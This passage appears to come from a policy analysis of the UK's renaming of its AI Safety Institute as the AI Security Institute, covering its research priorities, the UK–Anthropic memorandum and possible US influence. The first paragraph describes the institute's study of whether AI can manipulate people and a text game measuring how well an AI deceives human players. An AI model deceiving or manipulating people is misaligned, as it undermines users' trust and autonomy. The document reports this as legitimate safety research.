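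The record on wider social harm is more mixed. Meyer reported that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks", but the later agenda includes two strands of work on them. The human influence team studies whether AI can manipulate people, including through the one-sided emotional bonds that some users form with chatbots. In one experiment, a detective questions another player by text to work out that player's gender, and the other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. An AI system can take either role, so researchers can measure how well it deceives people and how well it detects their deception.

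The other strand, societal resilience, was new in 2025. It covers overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs, and instability when many AI agents interact in a market. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still featured a study of AI persuasion published in *Science*. After the renaming, the institute kept, and in some areas expanded, its research on societal harms that could affect the whole country, but it stopped studying whether AI treats particular groups unfairly.

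Kyle answered that others would deal with that question. This is partly sensible, because the founding paper had said that the institute should concentrate on research that others could not or would not do. A university can test a released chatbot for bias without access to state secrets, but it cannot easily test whether a model can explain how to make a weapon. However, neither of the programmes Kyle named has an obvious equivalent to the institute's early access to frontier models. Paying for remedies and encouraging firms to check the AI they buy are useful, but they do not replace an official test before release.

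Changing the institute's research plan would not be enough to reverse the decision. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the institute help build a British industry of independent AI testers. It describes the institute's current remit as that of "a security research body" and says the wider role would need a conscious political decision. Adding bias to the remit would presumably need one too, since ministers excluded it by name.

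### Defence and the agreement with Anthropic

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried instead that superficial checks in the name of security would lead to military AI systems being approved too early. She argued that evaluation therefore had to be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships". She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate the use of frontier models in defence, but warned that these models have security weaknesses of their own, and that an adversary might extract sensitive data on which a military model had been trained.

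The government had announced one of those partnerships alongside the new name. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. They agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and use public services online. Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on data about how people use its models, would help officials follow AI's effects on the economy. The two sides also intended to look at scientific research, support for start-ups and the security of the AI supply chain.

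The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and does not commit the government to buy anything. But it later led to DSIT choosing Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, that would first help people looking for work.

Khlaaf's demand for insulation applies to this arrangement, although she did not mention Anthropic. The memorandum also provides for AISI and Anthropic to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT was seeking Anthropic's help with public services while AISI, one of its own directorates, tested Anthropic's models. When the taskforce became an institute in 2023, ministers had separated testing AI from promoting it, at least on paper. The 2025 agreement covered both, and one minister signed it. There is no evidence that the agreement softened any test, and the new Sovereign AI unit, not AISI,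 handled the partnership. But DSIT's stake in Anthropic's products gave it a reason to want them to pass.

### Was Washington the reason?

Some observers thought the real motive was to please the Trump administration. Meyer described the change as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Washington. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) also interpreted it as alignment with American priorities.

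The timing made this conclusion easy to draw. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the leaders' declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Three days later, Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

A Downing Street spokesman said the refusal to sign "isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. The government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but found it unclear on global governance and weak on national security. Birtwistle said it was hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In July, Twycross (2025), a government minister,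 repeated the official reasons in a letter to a member of the Lords and noted that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. These statements concern the declaration, not the renaming, and a government acting to please Washington would probably have denied doing so anyway.

Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the change. Axios reported it two days after he spoke, and it would have been hard to arrange a joint team with the Home Office, a defence partnership and a signed agreement with Anthropic in that time. Donald Trump's return to office in January is a more plausible influence. One of his first acts was to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, so British officials had several weeks' notice of where American policy was going.

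The wording of the announcement is better evidence for the theory than its date. According to Meyer, many people thought the Paris declaration's references to inclusive AI had guaranteed that the US would refuse to sign, given the administration's hostility to diversity programmes. A public promise to avoid bias and free speech would suit the same administration, and the promise on free speech had little other purpose.

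There were also domestic reasons for the change. The government had published a plan to expand the use of AI weeks earlier, and had argued that people would adopt the technology faster if they trusted it. Kyle's warnings about losing control of AI also did not sound much like Vance. Alignment with Washington is a plausible part of the motive, but nobody has produced an internal document or an official's account that shows it.

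The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain's change, so Britain was not copying an American name. Congress had, however, been considering a new name since the previous year. Axios reported that a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would have established a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

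The American name was the bigger departure because it contains neither "safety" nor "security" and makes innovation part of the body's stated purpose. Kyle had said only that AISI's testing would not block innovation. The two bodies continued to work together. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain gave them a shared mission to promote "secure AI innovation", which included developing standards, improving the measurement of AI models and exchanging staff.
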